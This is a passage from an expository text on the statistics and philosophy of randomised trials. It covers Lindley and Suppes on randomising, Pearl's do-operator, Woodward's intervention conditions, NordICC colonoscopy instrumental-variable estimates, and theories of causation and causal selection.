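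Rolling separately for the severe and the mild cases is better still, because it makes the groups equal in severity by design. Statisticians call this blocking or stratifying, and Fisher, Lindley and Senn all favour using knowledge of factors like severity. Investigators who adjust for background factors afterwards should name those factors in advance. Maziarz cites a warning that someone free to pick from a few dozen factors can almost always find a combination that makes a useless treatment look good.

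Another option is to check the split before treatment begins and roll again if the groups are too unequal. According to the statistician William Cochran, Fisher would have done this, though Fisher never defended it in print. Economists often do it because they tend to know all their participants beforehand, whereas patients usually join a trial one at a time. Rolling again rules out the most lopsided draws, so the ordinary margin of error is too wide unless the statistician adjusts for the rerolling.

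### Lindley's argument and the urn

Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, asks why investigators should roll at all if they are willing to throw out a roll they dislike. Suppose all the treated men had one blood type and all the untreated men another. The investigators would notice and roll again. They might as well have written down any plausible split, checked it for such patterns and used it if it had none. Lindley calls a split that passes this check "haphazard", and a roll is merely a convenient way of getting one.

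The general argument is that if one experimental design is better than another, tossing a coin between them does worse on average than choosing the better one. If they are equally good, tossing a coin gains nothing.

Lindley's second argument is about how to analyse the data. Suppose you toss a coin to choose between two experiments, and you run the first. On his principle, the fact that you might have run the second doesn't affect the evidence. This conflicts with Fisher's test, where the 1 in 70 comes from comparing the split that the device produced with 69 others it might have produced. For Lindley those 69 are irrelevant, because a Bayesian should update only on how probable the actual data are under each hypothesis.

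Lindley still called the advice to randomise sensible, and he worried about hidden factors as much as Fisher did. But he objected to using the odds of the roll in the analysis.

Suppes (1983), in *Arguments for Randomizing*, replied to this kind of view as a self-described "semi-Bayesian". Suppose an urn holds fifty balls, either 15 black and 35 white or 35 black and 15 white. You may draw twelve, putting each back, and must then bet a hundred dollars on which mixture the urn holds. Suppes would insist on mixing the balls thoroughly before the first draw and again after every draw. If the balls are well mixed, the majority colour among the twelve points to the right answer about 88% of the time. If somebody has layered them by colour, nobody knows what that percentage is.

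This reply seems to answer Lindley's second argument in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian needs to know how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and in the urn example the mixing provides that knowledge. Physical randomising therefore matters even to someone who never calculates a figure like 1 in 70. The reply is less decisive where a good theory supplies the probabilities. Suppes himself says that randomising is often unnecessary in experiments that test a detailed model of behaviour, and often in physics too, because physicists are more confident that they have controlled the other causes.

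Suppes also considered scientists' reputations. A colleague who dislikes a result can always say that a hand-picked split favoured it, perhaps without the experimenter noticing. An experimenter who has announced a random scheme could bias the split only by deliberately breaking the scheme. Suppes compares this to perjury and calls it a mortal sin, whereas he considers letting bias creep into a hand-picked design only a venial one.

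### When experimenters disagree about what matters

Martinez and Teira describe a modern version of Lindley's argument, published by the economist Maximilian Kasy in 2016. An experimenter with definite views about which background factors matter can work out which split of the participants should give the smallest error. Choosing a split at random gives the average error of all the splits, which can't be smaller than the error of the best one.

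The calculation depends on the experimenter's views, which other people may not share. Martinez and Teira contrast Kasy's argument with a result by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues. However an experimenter divides the groups without using chance, someone could hold prior opinions that would keep them from being fully persuaded by the experiment's result. Randomising avoids this and reduces precision by only a limited amount. Kasy's argument holds for a lone experimenter who isn't trying to convince anyone else, while Banerjee's is about a community, which is closer to how people decide whether to approve drugs.

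Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright object that refusing to use what we already know is a poor way to make scientific progress. Martinez and Teira answer that a randomised experiment can still use this knowledge, because experimenters can block on the factors they agree about and randomise the rest.

That leaves Urbach's suggestion that any method without a known flaw will do. But a method can have a flaw that nobody has noticed yet. Surnames, for example, look like a harmless way to divide people, but they often follow region, religion or class. In 1991 Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used people's quarter of birth to study the effect of schooling on wages, since American school-leaving laws linked birth dates to years of schooling. Other respected researchers also thought that season of birth had nothing else to do with earnings. Two decades later Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman found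 that it was related to family background. A properly working random number generator can produce an unlucky split, as any method can, but nobody will later discover that its output was systematically related to people's backgrounds.

### The 2025 exchange

So far the case for randomising has rested on unmeasured causes. Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, argue that trials keep an advantage even when every confounder has been measured. Their paper, which drew several replies when a journal published it in 2025, opens with a passage in which Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed causal diagrams, denies that trials deserve special status. According to Pearl, a causal diagram explains why trials work and shows when adjusting for the right factors would give the same answer.

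Aronow and colleagues reply that a diagram can guarantee the right answer only with data on the entire population. One of their simulations shows what can go wrong with a smaller sample. Each patient has one recorded background number between 0 and 1, and the simulation divides that range into very narrow bins, a hundred for every patient. In alternate bins, patients have a 90% chance of getting the treatment and a 90% chance of recovering. In the other bins, both chances are 10%. On average, 82% of the treated patients recover and 18% of the untreated do, even though the treatment has no effect.

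The background number explains all of this, and the analysts know it. But to adjust for it, they need treated and untreated patients from the same bin, and there are so many bins that hardly any contain two patients. Recruiting more patients doesn't help, because the number of bins in the simulation grows in proportion to the number of patients.

Analysts who know each patient's chance of treatment, as they would if they had set it, can divide each treated patient's recovery by that chance. Of 100 patients in the 90% bins, 90 get the treatment and 81 of those recover, which counts as 81 ÷ 0.9 = 90. Of 100 in the 10% bins, 10 get it and 1 recovers, which counts as 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. That makes 100 recoveries among 200 patients, or 50%. For untreated patients, the analysts divide by the chance of going untreated, which gives 9 ÷ 0.1 + 9 ÷ 0.9 = 100 recoveries, also 50%, so the false effect disappears.

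The example is deliberately extreme, and real chances of treatment seldom vary so abruptly. If they change smoothly with age or blood pressure, analysts can compare patients who are similar but not identical. But analysts cannot verify that smoothness from the data, and someone who knows the chances doesn't need to assume it. The argument does require that everyone takes the assigned treatment and that the investigators record every outcome.

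Random assignment is not enough on its own, because analysts also need to know the probabilities. Aronow and colleagues mention recommendation software that assigns things to users partly at random but usually keeps no record of the probabilities it used. Analysts then have to adjust for the software's inputs, much as they would if chance had played no part.

The replies accepted that trials are special but disagreed about why. *Why are RCTs the Gold Standard?* argues that the key difference is epistemological (about how we come to know things) rather than statistical. *Enough? (2025)* calls the statistical argument "unimpeachable" but asks what trials are supposed to be enough for. It argues that trials are special because of what experimenters do, since a trial is the only research method that creates a counterfactual world. These positions are closer than they sound, because building the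 chances of treatment into the assignment both lets investigators know those chances and changes who gets the drug.

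## What must an event do to count as an intervention, and does a dice roll do it?

A barometer's needle drops before a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. The reading can therefore predict storms very well, but pushing the needle down by hand has no effect on the weather. To tell predicting from causing, we have to ask what would happen if somebody set the reading instead of looking at it.

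Suppose the pressure in some town is low on 20 days out of 100, and the barometer's needle always shows it. Storms come on 12 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80, so the chance of a storm given a low reading is 60%. Then a child tapes the needle to "low" and leaves it there for the next 100 days. Storms still come on 16 of them, so the chance of a storm while the needle is taped to "low" is 16%, the same as the overall rate before.

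P(storm | needle low) is the chance of a storm given that we see a low needle. Judea Pearl, the developer of causal diagrams, points out in the lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* that probability theory has no way to write the chance of a storm given that somebody sets the needle to low, because the vertical bar already means "given that we see". Pearl added an operator called "do", which lets us write this chance as P(storm | do(needle low)). In the town with the taped needle, P(storm | needle low) is 60% and P(storm | do(needle low)) is 16%.

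Seeing and setting can even give opposite results about whether a drug helps. When doctors chose the treatment for the 400 invented pneumonia patients, P(recovery | drug) was 50% and P(recovery | no drug) was 60%. But 60% would recover if somebody gave the drug to all 400, and 50% if nobody got it, so P(recovery | do(drug)) is 60% and P(recovery | do(no drug)) is 50%.

Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why*, describe a shop manager who wants to know how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales of dental floss. The sales records may include weeks when toothpaste cost twice as much. But perhaps toothpaste was scarce in those weeks and every other shop had raised the price too. Customers who can't find it cheaper elsewhere may behave differently from customers who can.

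### Crossing out an equation

Pearl explains setting a variable by modelling the world as a collection of separate mechanisms, each with its own equation. The lecture's example is a circuit with two parts. A multiplier doubles its input, so Y = 2X, and an adder adds one to the result, so Z = Y + 1. With an input of 3, Y is 6 and Z is 7. To predict what happens when an engineer forces Y to 0, we replace Y = 2X with Y = 0, because the multiplier no longer controls Y. The adder still works, so Z becomes 1. X remains 3, because nothing in the circuit runs backwards from Y to X.

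An intervention on a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, gives it a new value and leaves every other mechanism alone. Pearl calls this surgery on the equations. Y is a cause of Z if, after the surgery, the value of Z depends on the value we gave to Y.

The surgery requires knowing which equation belongs to which part. We could rearrange the same two equations as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, which have exactly the same solutions but describe a different circuit, in which Z feeds Y and Y feeds X. Someone who only observed the three values could not tell the two circuits apart. But forcing Y to be 0 in the new circuit means crossing out Y = Z − 1, so X becomes 0 and Z doesn't change.

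In an ordinary hospital, a patient's condition influences the doctor's judgement, which in turn influences whether the patient gets the drug. Pearl distinguishes two things that a randomised trial does to this link. The investigators replace it with a new one when they put patients into groups and persuade them to follow the group's treatment. They also tie the new link to a coin flip, which ensures that the old one is broken, because nothing we could measure about a patient influences the coin. Investigators who picked the groups themselves would also replace the doctor's judgement, but possibly with a very similar judgement of their own.

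The statistician Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, thinks causal reasoning doesn't need a new operator. He labels each set of data by whether somebody imposed the drug, imposed its absence, or left the choice to an outside source. Hospital records can show the effect of imposing a treatment only if patients who got that treatment have the same chance of recovery whether somebody imposed it or their doctors chose it. The pneumonia patients don't meet this condition, because 50% recover when doctors choose the drug for them and 60% when somebody imposes it on everyone.

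### Woodward's four conditions

Pearl's surgery is an operation on a model, and it leaves open what kind of event in a hospital would have the same result. The philosopher James Woodward, partly in work with Christopher Hitchcock, drew up four conditions that such an event has to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states them for an intervention I on a variable X with respect to another variable Y. In Maria's trial, I is the roll, X is the drug and Y is recovery. In plain words:

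- The intervention alone fixes the treatment, so whatever used to influence the treatment no longer does.
- The intervention does not affect the outcome by any route that bypasses the treatment.
- The intervention has no cause that also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the treatment.
- The intervention leaves the outcome's other causes as they were.

Outside a trial, several things would help determine whether Maria got the drug. In the trial, the roll alone determines it, because she has agreed in advance to take whatever it assigns and the nurse follows the rule. The nurse is a link in the chain from the roll to the drug, and would count as a second cause only if she sometimes departed from the assignment.

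Ensuring that the roll affects recovery only through the drug is harder. Patients who know that they are getting a new drug may recover faster because they know it, even if the drug is chemically useless. Recovery would then depend on the roll even though the drug did nothing. Investigators guard against this by using a placebo, a dummy pill that looks like the real one, and by not telling patients or staff who has which. Maria's trial had no placebo, and she knew that a three meant the new drug, so the design does nothing to rule out this effect.

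Assigning treatment by die roll meets the condition about shared causes. A doctor's prescription violates it, because the patient's illness influences both the prescription and the outcome. An experimenter who sets a barometer needle after checking the air pressure also violates it, even if she chooses freely. The die roll meets the condition only if the nurse has to accept the first result. If she rolls again whenever a frail patient draws the drug, frailty becomes a cause of the final number as well as the outcome.

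The roll can't change Maria's age or the state of her lungs, because both were settled before it. It could change causes of recovery that come later. If nurses check more often on patients who have the drug, the roll affects recovery through nursing as well as through the drug. Treating both groups on the same wards, with the same nursing schedule, prevents this. If chance puts more severe cases in one group, the condition still holds, because the roll didn't make any patient more ill.

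All four conditions concern what causes what, and none refers to a person, purpose or choice. According to the Stanford entry, when a human act qualifies as an intervention, it does so because of its causal features, not because it is free or deliberate. A hospital computer that draws the numbers with nobody present meets the conditions as well as the nurse does, provided each patient receives the assigned pills.

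### Is the definition circular?

According to the interventionist theory of causation, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. But an intervention on X must itself cause X to change, and Woodward's conditions add several more causal requirements. Critics have long complained that theories of this kind are circular.

The Stanford entry accepts much of the complaint, agreeing that nobody can use the idea of an intervention to translate causal claims into non-causal ones. It denies that the circle is vicious, because Woodward's conditions do not include the causal fact under test. To check that the roll was an intervention, Maria's investigators need to know that it fixed who got the drug, that it could affect recovery only through the drug, that nothing relevant to recovery influenced it, and that it left the other causes of recovery unchanged. They could know all of this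 about a drug nobody had ever taken, and they then learn whether it works by comparing the two groups.

Pearl's version is more vulnerable to the complaint. It requires an intervention to leave every mechanism intact except the one that used to set the treatment, and the mechanisms left intact include whatever connects the treatment to the outcome, which is what the investigators want to find out about. Woodward framed his conditions partly to avoid this difficulty. The entry also gives a reason to expect that some definition can avoid it. People learn about effects from experiments, and it is hard to see how they could if they had to know a treatment's effects before recognising an intervention on it.

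We also need evidence for the other causal facts. We know from everyday experience and earlier experiments that pneumonia doesn't affect how dice land, and both relied on further causal knowledge. This matters to a philosopher who wants to know what causation ultimately consists of, but much less to Maria's investigators, who have far better grounds for their beliefs about the die than for any belief about the new drug.

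The interventionist theory also has enough content to conflict with its rivals. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. An intervention that got the plant watered would have saved it, so on the interventionist theory the failure was a cause of the death. Some philosophers hold that a cause must transfer something physical, such as energy or momentum, to its effect. A failure to water transfers nothing, so on their view it is not a cause. Doctors who say that withholding a drug caused deaths are siding with the interventionists.

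### When people refuse what the roll assigns

Maria could have joined the trial, been assigned the drug and never taken it. A patient in the usual-care group could have got the drug from another doctor. In either case, something besides the roll influenced who took the drug, so the roll does not meet the condition that it alone determines the treatment. Statisticians call this non-compliance, and few large trials avoid it entirely.

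Most of the people invited to have a colonoscopy in the NordICC trial did not have one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the whole of the large bowel with a camera and can remove growths that might turn into cancer. The trial's first report, *Effect of Colonoscopy Screening on Risks of Colorectal Cancer and Related Death* (2022), describes how the researchers took healthy people aged 55 to 64 from population registries in Poland, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, randomly chose a third of them to be invited to a single colonoscopy, and left the rest to their usual care. Data rules kept the Dutch participants out of the analysis. Of the 28,220 people invited in the other three countries, 11,843 (42%) had the colonoscopy. The share ranged from 33% in Poland to 61% in Norway, according to *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists*.

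The random draw was an intervention on who received an invitation. It had less influence on who had a colonoscopy, because people's worries, schedules and dislike of the procedure mattered as much as before. Some philosophers and statisticians call this a "soft" intervention, which adds an outside cause of the treatment without removing the existing ones. Another example is when researchers randomly give people extra money on top of whatever they already earn.

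The safest analysis of such a trial is the intention-to-treat comparison, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they then took. After ten years, the risk of bowel cancer was 0.98% in the invited group and 1.20% in the uninvited group. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) extended the comparison to 13 years, when the risks were 1.46% and 1.80%. Random assignment protects this gap of 0.34 percentage points from selection bias, but the gap measures the effect of an invitation. Most of the invited people didn't have a colonoscopy, so the procedure can't have prevented cancer in them.

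Angrist, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials* that comparing people by the treatment they received brings selection bias back in. Comparing those who had the colonoscopy with those who didn't would do this, because the dice roll determined only who got a letter, and people chose whether to act on it.

### Dividing by the uptake

It is possible to estimate the effect of the colonoscopy itself without comparing people by their own choices. The reasoning is easiest to follow with 10,000 invited and 10,000 uninvited people. At the 13-year risks, 146 of the invited people develop bowel cancer and 180 of the uninvited, a difference of 34. About 4,200 of the invited people had the colonoscopy. Because the invitations were random, the uninvited group also contains about 4,200 people who would have gone if somebody had invited them, although nobody can say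 which ones they are. Each group contains about 5,800 people who would stay at home either way. If the letter made no difference to the health of the people who stayed at home, they had about the same number of cancers in both groups. The whole difference of 34 must then have arisen among the 4,200, which is about 81 in every 10,000. As a formula:

effect on those who had the test because of the invitation = (cancer risk if invited − cancer risk if not) ÷ (uptake if invited − uptake if not)

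With the trial's figures, this is (1.46 − 1.80) ÷ (0.42 − 0), or about −0.81 percentage points. The American Gastroenterological Association's news report *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* gives the trial team's own estimate as a risk of 1.00% with screening against 1.80% without, a difference of 0.80 points. By these figures, doctors would need to invite 294 people to prevent one cancer, but only about 125 would need to have the colonoscopy.

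Economists call the random invitation an instrumental variable, and the result of the division a local average treatment effect. *Instrumental variables methods reconcile intention-to-screen effects across pragmatic cancer screening trials* (Angrist and Hull, 2023) applied the method to NordICC's ten-year data and to four trials of sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower part of the bowel. The table gives percentage-point reductions in cancer risk after about 10 to 12 years.

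| Trial | Uptake among the invited | Reduction from being invited | Reduction from being screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NordICC (Poland, Norway, Sweden) | 42% | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| SCORE (Italy) | 58% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| NORCCAP (Norway) | 63% | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| UKFSST (United Kingdom) | 71% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| PLCO (United States) | 87% | 0.37 | 0.42 |

NordICC's figure for being invited is 0.19 here and 0.22 in the trial's first report because Angrist and Hull used the plain share of each group that had developed cancer. The British invitations seem to have worked about twice as well as NordICC's, but when each effect is divided by uptake, the two trials differ by only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. Uptake probably accounts for much of the original difference. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, though, because NordICC's 0.44 has a standard error of 0.17. Examining the whole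 bowel might be expected to prevent noticeably more cancers than examining part of it, but the data are too imprecise to show whether it does.

Comparing the people who had the colonoscopy with the uninvited group would have hidden nearly half of the benefit. After ten years, about 0.86% of the people who had the colonoscopy had developed cancer, only 0.24 points less than the 1.10% in the uninvited group. If the colonoscopy lowered their risk by 0.44 points, as the division suggests, their risk without it would have been 1.30%, so they were probably in more danger to begin with. Angrist and Hull's explanation is that people who take up screening tend to be older and to have more health concerns that raise their risk. The same kind of selection made hospitals look harmful in the American survey.

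### What the division assumes

The invitation has to be random and has to increase uptake. NordICC's researchers randomised the invitations and could observe whether uptake increased. The formula also assumes that nobody would have a colonoscopy only if they were not invited. There can't have been many such people in NordICC, because registry data from Norway and Poland suggest that hardly anyone in the uninvited group had a screening colonoscopy.

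The doubtful assumption is the exclusion condition, which applies Woodward's ban on side routes to the invitation: the letter must affect cancer risk only by getting people to have the test. Suppose that it also led people to eat better or see a doctor sooner, and that these changes lowered the risk of everyone invited by 0.05 points. Only 0.29 of the 0.34 points would then come from the colonoscopy, and the effect on those who had it would be 0.69 points instead of 0.81. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* lists exclusion among the conditions that investigators can't verify. It can be expected to hold when a placebo keeps everyone from knowing their group, but people know whether they have been invited to a colonoscopy. Angrist and Hull still find it plausible for screening trials, because an offer of screening has no value beyond encouraging people to be screened. That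 is a reasonable judgement about people's behaviour, but randomising the invitations doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the result applies only to people who had the colonoscopy because of the invitation. Hernán and Robins point out that it is usually impossible to identify these people individually. Angrist and Hull reply that doctors need only know what such people are like on average, which can be learned from the data. In these trials, these people's demographic characteristics resembled those of the participants as a whole.

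Estimating what would happen if everybody had the colonoscopy requires a further assumption, for example that it would lower the risk of those who refused by as many percentage points as it did for those who accepted. A second NordICC paper, *Effect of colonoscopy screening on risks of colorectal cancer and related death* (2025), applied several such assumptions to the ten-year data. The estimated reduction in cancer risk ranged from 35% to 41%, so the choice among these assumptions made little difference.

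Dividing by the uptake magnifies the margin of error along with the estimate, so it doesn't make an uncertain result more certain. After 13 years, 0.41% of the invited group and 0.47% of the uninvited group had died of bowel cancer, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Dividing this 0.06-point gap by the uptake of 0.42 gives a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points among those who had the colonoscopy. But Kaminski and colleagues report a 95% interval for this effect that runs from a 74% reduction in deaths to a 25% increase. Only about half as many uninvited people had died of bowel cancer as the researchers expected when they designed the trial, possibly because treatment had improved, and so few deaths make a difference between the groups hard to detect.

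## Is the roll itself a cause of the recovery, and why does that sound odd?

Taken literally, the result of the colonoscopy trial is that a random draw prevented about 34 bowel cancers per 10,000 people it selected for an invitation. Hardly anybody would put it that way; most people would credit the colonoscopy or the doctors who performed it.

Maria's trial is odd in the same way. If the drug cured her, the roll seems to have cured her too, because she would not have had the drug without it. Whether that follows depends partly on what a cause is, which philosophers disagree about, and partly on a fact about Maria that we cannot learn from the trial.

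### The die under four theories of causation

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences links the two. If Maria would still have been ill on the tenth day without the drug, then she would still have been ill if the die had shown a four. Therefore, on Lewis's theory, the roll is a cause of her recovery, just as the drug is.

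Dependence alone would miss some causes. *What Explains Causal Selection?* (Woodward, 2026) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, even though her throw caused it. Maria's drug may be like Suzy's rock, if it cleared her infection on the fourth day and her own immune system would have cleared it by the eighth. Lewis's chains of dependence handle some cases of this kind but not Suzy and Billy's, and he later revised the theory more than once.

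If we trace causes through chains, we also count too many things as causes. Suppose the drug gives Maria a rash, the nurse treats it with an ointment, and by the tenth day her skin is clear. The roll led to the rash, the rash led to the ointment, and the ointment cleared her skin, so we would have to conclude that the roll caused her clear skin, even though her skin would have been clear all along if the die had shown a four. Lewis accepted conclusions like this one, but Hitchcock and others reject the rule that a cause of a cause is always a cause.

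Other philosophers hold that a cause is something that raises the probability of its effect. In the invented trial of 400, 60% of the patients with the drug recover and 50% of those without it, so rolling an odd number raises a patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. Suppes, who defended randomising with his urn, had published a theory of this kind in 1970. In his terms the roll would be an indirect cause, because once we know that Maria took the drug, knowing the number on the die doesn't change our estimate of her chances.

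This theory is easier to apply to the die than to a doctor's prescription. When the doctors chose, they mostly treated the sickest, so patients with a prescription were less likely to recover. A defender of the theory therefore has to compare equally ill patients to get the right answer about prescriptions. With the die, simply comparing patients who rolled odd and even numbers is enough. But the raised probability applies to everyone who rolled an odd number, including those who would have recovered anyway, so it does not show whether the roll caused Maria's recovery.

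Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed the theory that a cause must be connected to its effect by a physical process that carries something like energy or momentum. An unbroken process runs from the die to Maria, as light travels from the die to the nurse's eye, signals from her brain to her hand, and the pill from her hand to Maria's stomach. But light comes off the die whichever face is up, and it carries the die's colour along with the number. Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Mind the Gap*, mention a similar objection about billiards. A cue passes chalk to the ball as well as momentum, but the chalk doesn't make the ball move. To explain why the number matters and the colour doesn't, we have to consider what the nurse would have done if the number had been different.

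The theories disagree most sharply about patients who roll an even number. Tom rolls a four, gets the usual care and stays ill, though the drug would have cured him. On Lewis's theory, the roll is a cause of his still being ill. On the transfer theory it isn't, because nothing that kept him ill passed from the die to his lungs. Dowe accepts this and calls such cases "quasi-causation", meaning that a real causal process would have occurred if things had gone differently. The same problem can arise for the drug itself. Penicillin kills bacteria by stopping them from finishing their cell walls, so a patient's recovery depends partly on something not happening. Since a trial compares getting a drug with not getting it, a theory that treats withholding as a lesser kind of causation fits its results poorly.

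Interventionists ask what would happen if somebody set the die by hand. Turning it to a three instead of a four would change what the nurse gives the patient and raise the recovery rate by 10 points. The roll is therefore a cause of recovery in this trial. If somebody also fixed the treatment, turning the die would make no difference to recovery, as the exclusion condition requires. Woodward treats the overall effect and the effect along a particular route as answers to different causal questions. For Suzy's rock, interventionists hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle and ask whether the bottle would have broken without her throw.

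A cause of the treatment need not be a cause of the recovery. The roll caused Maria to get the drug, but if the drug had no effect on her and her immune system cleared the infection, the roll was not a cause of her recovery.

### How likely is it that the drug cured Maria?

Maria is one of the treated patients who recovered. To work out how many of these patients recovered because of the drug, meaning they would have stayed ill without it, we can sort 100 typical patients into four kinds. Some recover with or without the drug, and we call their number A.

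- Sixty of the 100 would recover with the drug. A of these would recover anyway, so the drug helps 60 − A.
- Fifty would recover without the drug. A of these would also recover with it, so the drug harms 50 − A, who recover only if they don't take it.
- The remaining patients stay ill either way. Their number is 100 − A − (60 − A) − (50 − A), which is A − 10.

None of these numbers can be negative. The number harmed is 50 − A, so A is at most 50, and the number who stay ill either way is A − 10, so A is at least 10. The drug helps 60 − A patients, which is therefore between 10 and 50. Sixty of the 100 recover with the drug, so the chance that one of them recovered because of it is between 10/60 and 50/60, or 1/6 and 5/6.

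| Kind of patient | Number if the drug helps as few as possible | Number if it helps as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50 | 10 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 10 | 50 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 40 |
| Stays ill either way | 40 | 0 |
| *Recovers if treated* | *60* | *60* |
| *Recovers if untreated* | *50* | *50* |

The trial's two recovery rates give us only the last two rows, which are the same in both columns. In one column the drug is harmless and helps a few people, while in the other it cures half the patients and keeps another two-fifths ill. A trial with a million patients would measure the 60% and the 50% more precisely, but it would not show which column is closer to the truth.

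Pearl calls the chance we are after the "probability of necessity". Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, showed how to bound it using experiments, ordinary records or both. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) lists legal responsibility among its uses. If the 60% and 50% were rates of kidney damage rather than recovery, a court might ask whether the drug more likely than not caused one patient's damage. The trial could not settle this, because the chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6, and so above or below one half.

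Knowing more about the patients narrows the range. Among the mild cases, 80% recover with the drug and 70% without it. Since 80 + 70 is 50 more than 100, at least 50 of every 100 must recover either way, so the drug helps at most 30. If a mild patient recovered on the drug, the probability that the drug caused the recovery is therefore between 10/80 and 30/80. Among the severe cases, 40% recover with the drug and 30% without it, and the range is 10/40 to 40/40. In the trial of 400, 80 mild and 40 severe patients recovered on the drug, and the drug caused at most 30 + 40 = 70 of these 120 recoveries. The upper limit for a recovered patient of unknown severity falls from 5/6 to 7/12, while the lower limit stays at 1/6.

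Mueller, Li and Pearl point out that even very detailed information about patients does not turn such a range into an exact figure, because nobody can test both possibilities on one person. An assumption can. If we assume the drug never harms anyone, the number harmed is zero, A is 50, and the chance is exactly 1/6. Finding a subgroup with a lower recovery rate on the drug would refute this assumption, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it. For a lasting condition such as asthma, doctors can repeatedly alternate the drug and a placebo in one patient, and assume that the patient is in much the same state each time. They can't do this for Maria, because she has only one bout of pneumonia to recover from.

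If the nurse follows the rule and the number affects Maria only through the drug, then Maria owes her recovery to the roll exactly when she owes it to the drug. So on the theories that rely on what would have happened otherwise, the chance that the roll was a cause of her recovery is also between 1/6 and 5/6.

### Why the drug gets the credit

If either both the drug and the roll count as causes or neither does, we need to explain why we name only the drug. Philosophers call this the problem of causal selection. According to Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (2015), most of them have followed John Stuart Mill in thinking that the answer can only be practical and depend on what we happen to care about. Lewis called such selection "invidious discrimination" and declined to theorise about it. More recent work suggests that people select causes in fairly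 regular ways.

People tend to pick out as the cause whatever breaks a rule. In an experiment that Woodward describes, a secretary keeps pens on her desk, which the department's staff are allowed to take and professors are not. A staff member and a professor each take one, and the secretary has no pen when she needs to write down an important message. Both contributed to the problem, but participants agree more strongly that the professor caused it. Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that such judgments are useful because they direct attention to the thing it would make most sense to change, which here is the professor's behaviour.

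People also pick out rare events as causes, even when nobody is to blame. In animations by Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, two balls had to get past two blockers to knock a third ball through a gate. When both got through, viewers overwhelmingly named the ball that the blockers usually stopped as the cause.

Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe proposed a score in 2017 that fits most of these results. It multiplies how necessary a factor is by how often the factor is absent, multiplies how sufficient it is by how often it is present, and adds the two products. Take a forest where lightning strikes on 10% of days, leaves are dry on 80%, and a fire needs both. The score for lightning is 1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.98, and the score for dry leaves is 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, which fits with how people usually blame the lightning. But when the blockers stopped both balls, the score implied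 that viewers would name the ball that usually got stopped, and they chose each ball about half the time.

This score can't explain why we prefer the drug to the roll as a cause. Half the patients in Maria's trial get an odd number, and the same half get the drug. The odd number and the drug are equally rare, necessary and sufficient, so they have the same score, and neither breaks a rule.

The drug would help patients like Maria outside the trial, in another hospital, under another doctor, or next year, but an odd number helps only where a nurse follows this particular rule. The designers could just as easily have given the drug to patients with even numbers, and then rolling a three would have kept Maria from getting it. Woodward has long argued that people value causal relationships that hold when circumstances change, and regard them as especially good examples of causation. The claim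 that the roll caused Maria's recovery can therefore be true but of almost no use to anyone who wants to cure pneumonia.

The cause we name also depends on who is asking. Woodward imagines a malnourished patient who dies of an infection that a healthy person would have survived. A coroner would probably write down the infection. A public health researcher might name malnutrition, because some other infection would probably have killed the patient if this one hadn't. The roll is also the right answer to some questions. If an equally ill woman in the next bed asks why Maria got the new drug and she didn't, the only correct answer is that Maria's die showed an odd number.

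### Why the doctor gets the credit

Outside a trial, people often credit the doctor as well as the drug. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of why in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that when we trace an outcome back to its causes, we usually stop at a free and deliberate human act. If a man drops a lighted cigarette in dry undergrowth and an ordinary breeze fans the flames until the forest burns down, he caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. The breeze and the petrol both spread the fire, but only the stranger's act replaces the first man's as the cause.

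A doctor who decides to prescribe a drug is in the stranger's position. A colleague's advice may have prompted the prescription, but we don't usually say that the colleague cured the patient. In the trial nobody takes the doctor's place, because neither the nurse nor the designers chose the drug for Maria, and the die can't be responsible for anything. We can say that the drug cured Maria, but not that any one person did, which is probably much of the reason why crediting the roll sounds odd.

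Responsibility also affects how we describe Tom, who rolled a four. If the drug were already standard treatment and a doctor forgot to prescribe it, people would readily say that the lapse kept Tom ill. In the trial he goes without the same drug and stays just as ill, but nobody has neglected a duty, because nobody yet knows that the drug works. Woodward discusses a similar example, in which people blame a plant's death on the gardener who failed to water it and not on the Queen, who didn't water it either. Such judgments are about which cause to single out. Other causal questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's duties, so Woodward does not think these judgments make causation itself a matter of opinion.

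### Learning about causes from what people do

The habit of connecting causes with people starts early. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call imagined an ape that sees the wind shake a branch until fruit falls. They thought most primate experts would be amazed if the ape then shook the branch itself. Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues tested something similar with young children in *Just do it?* (2010).

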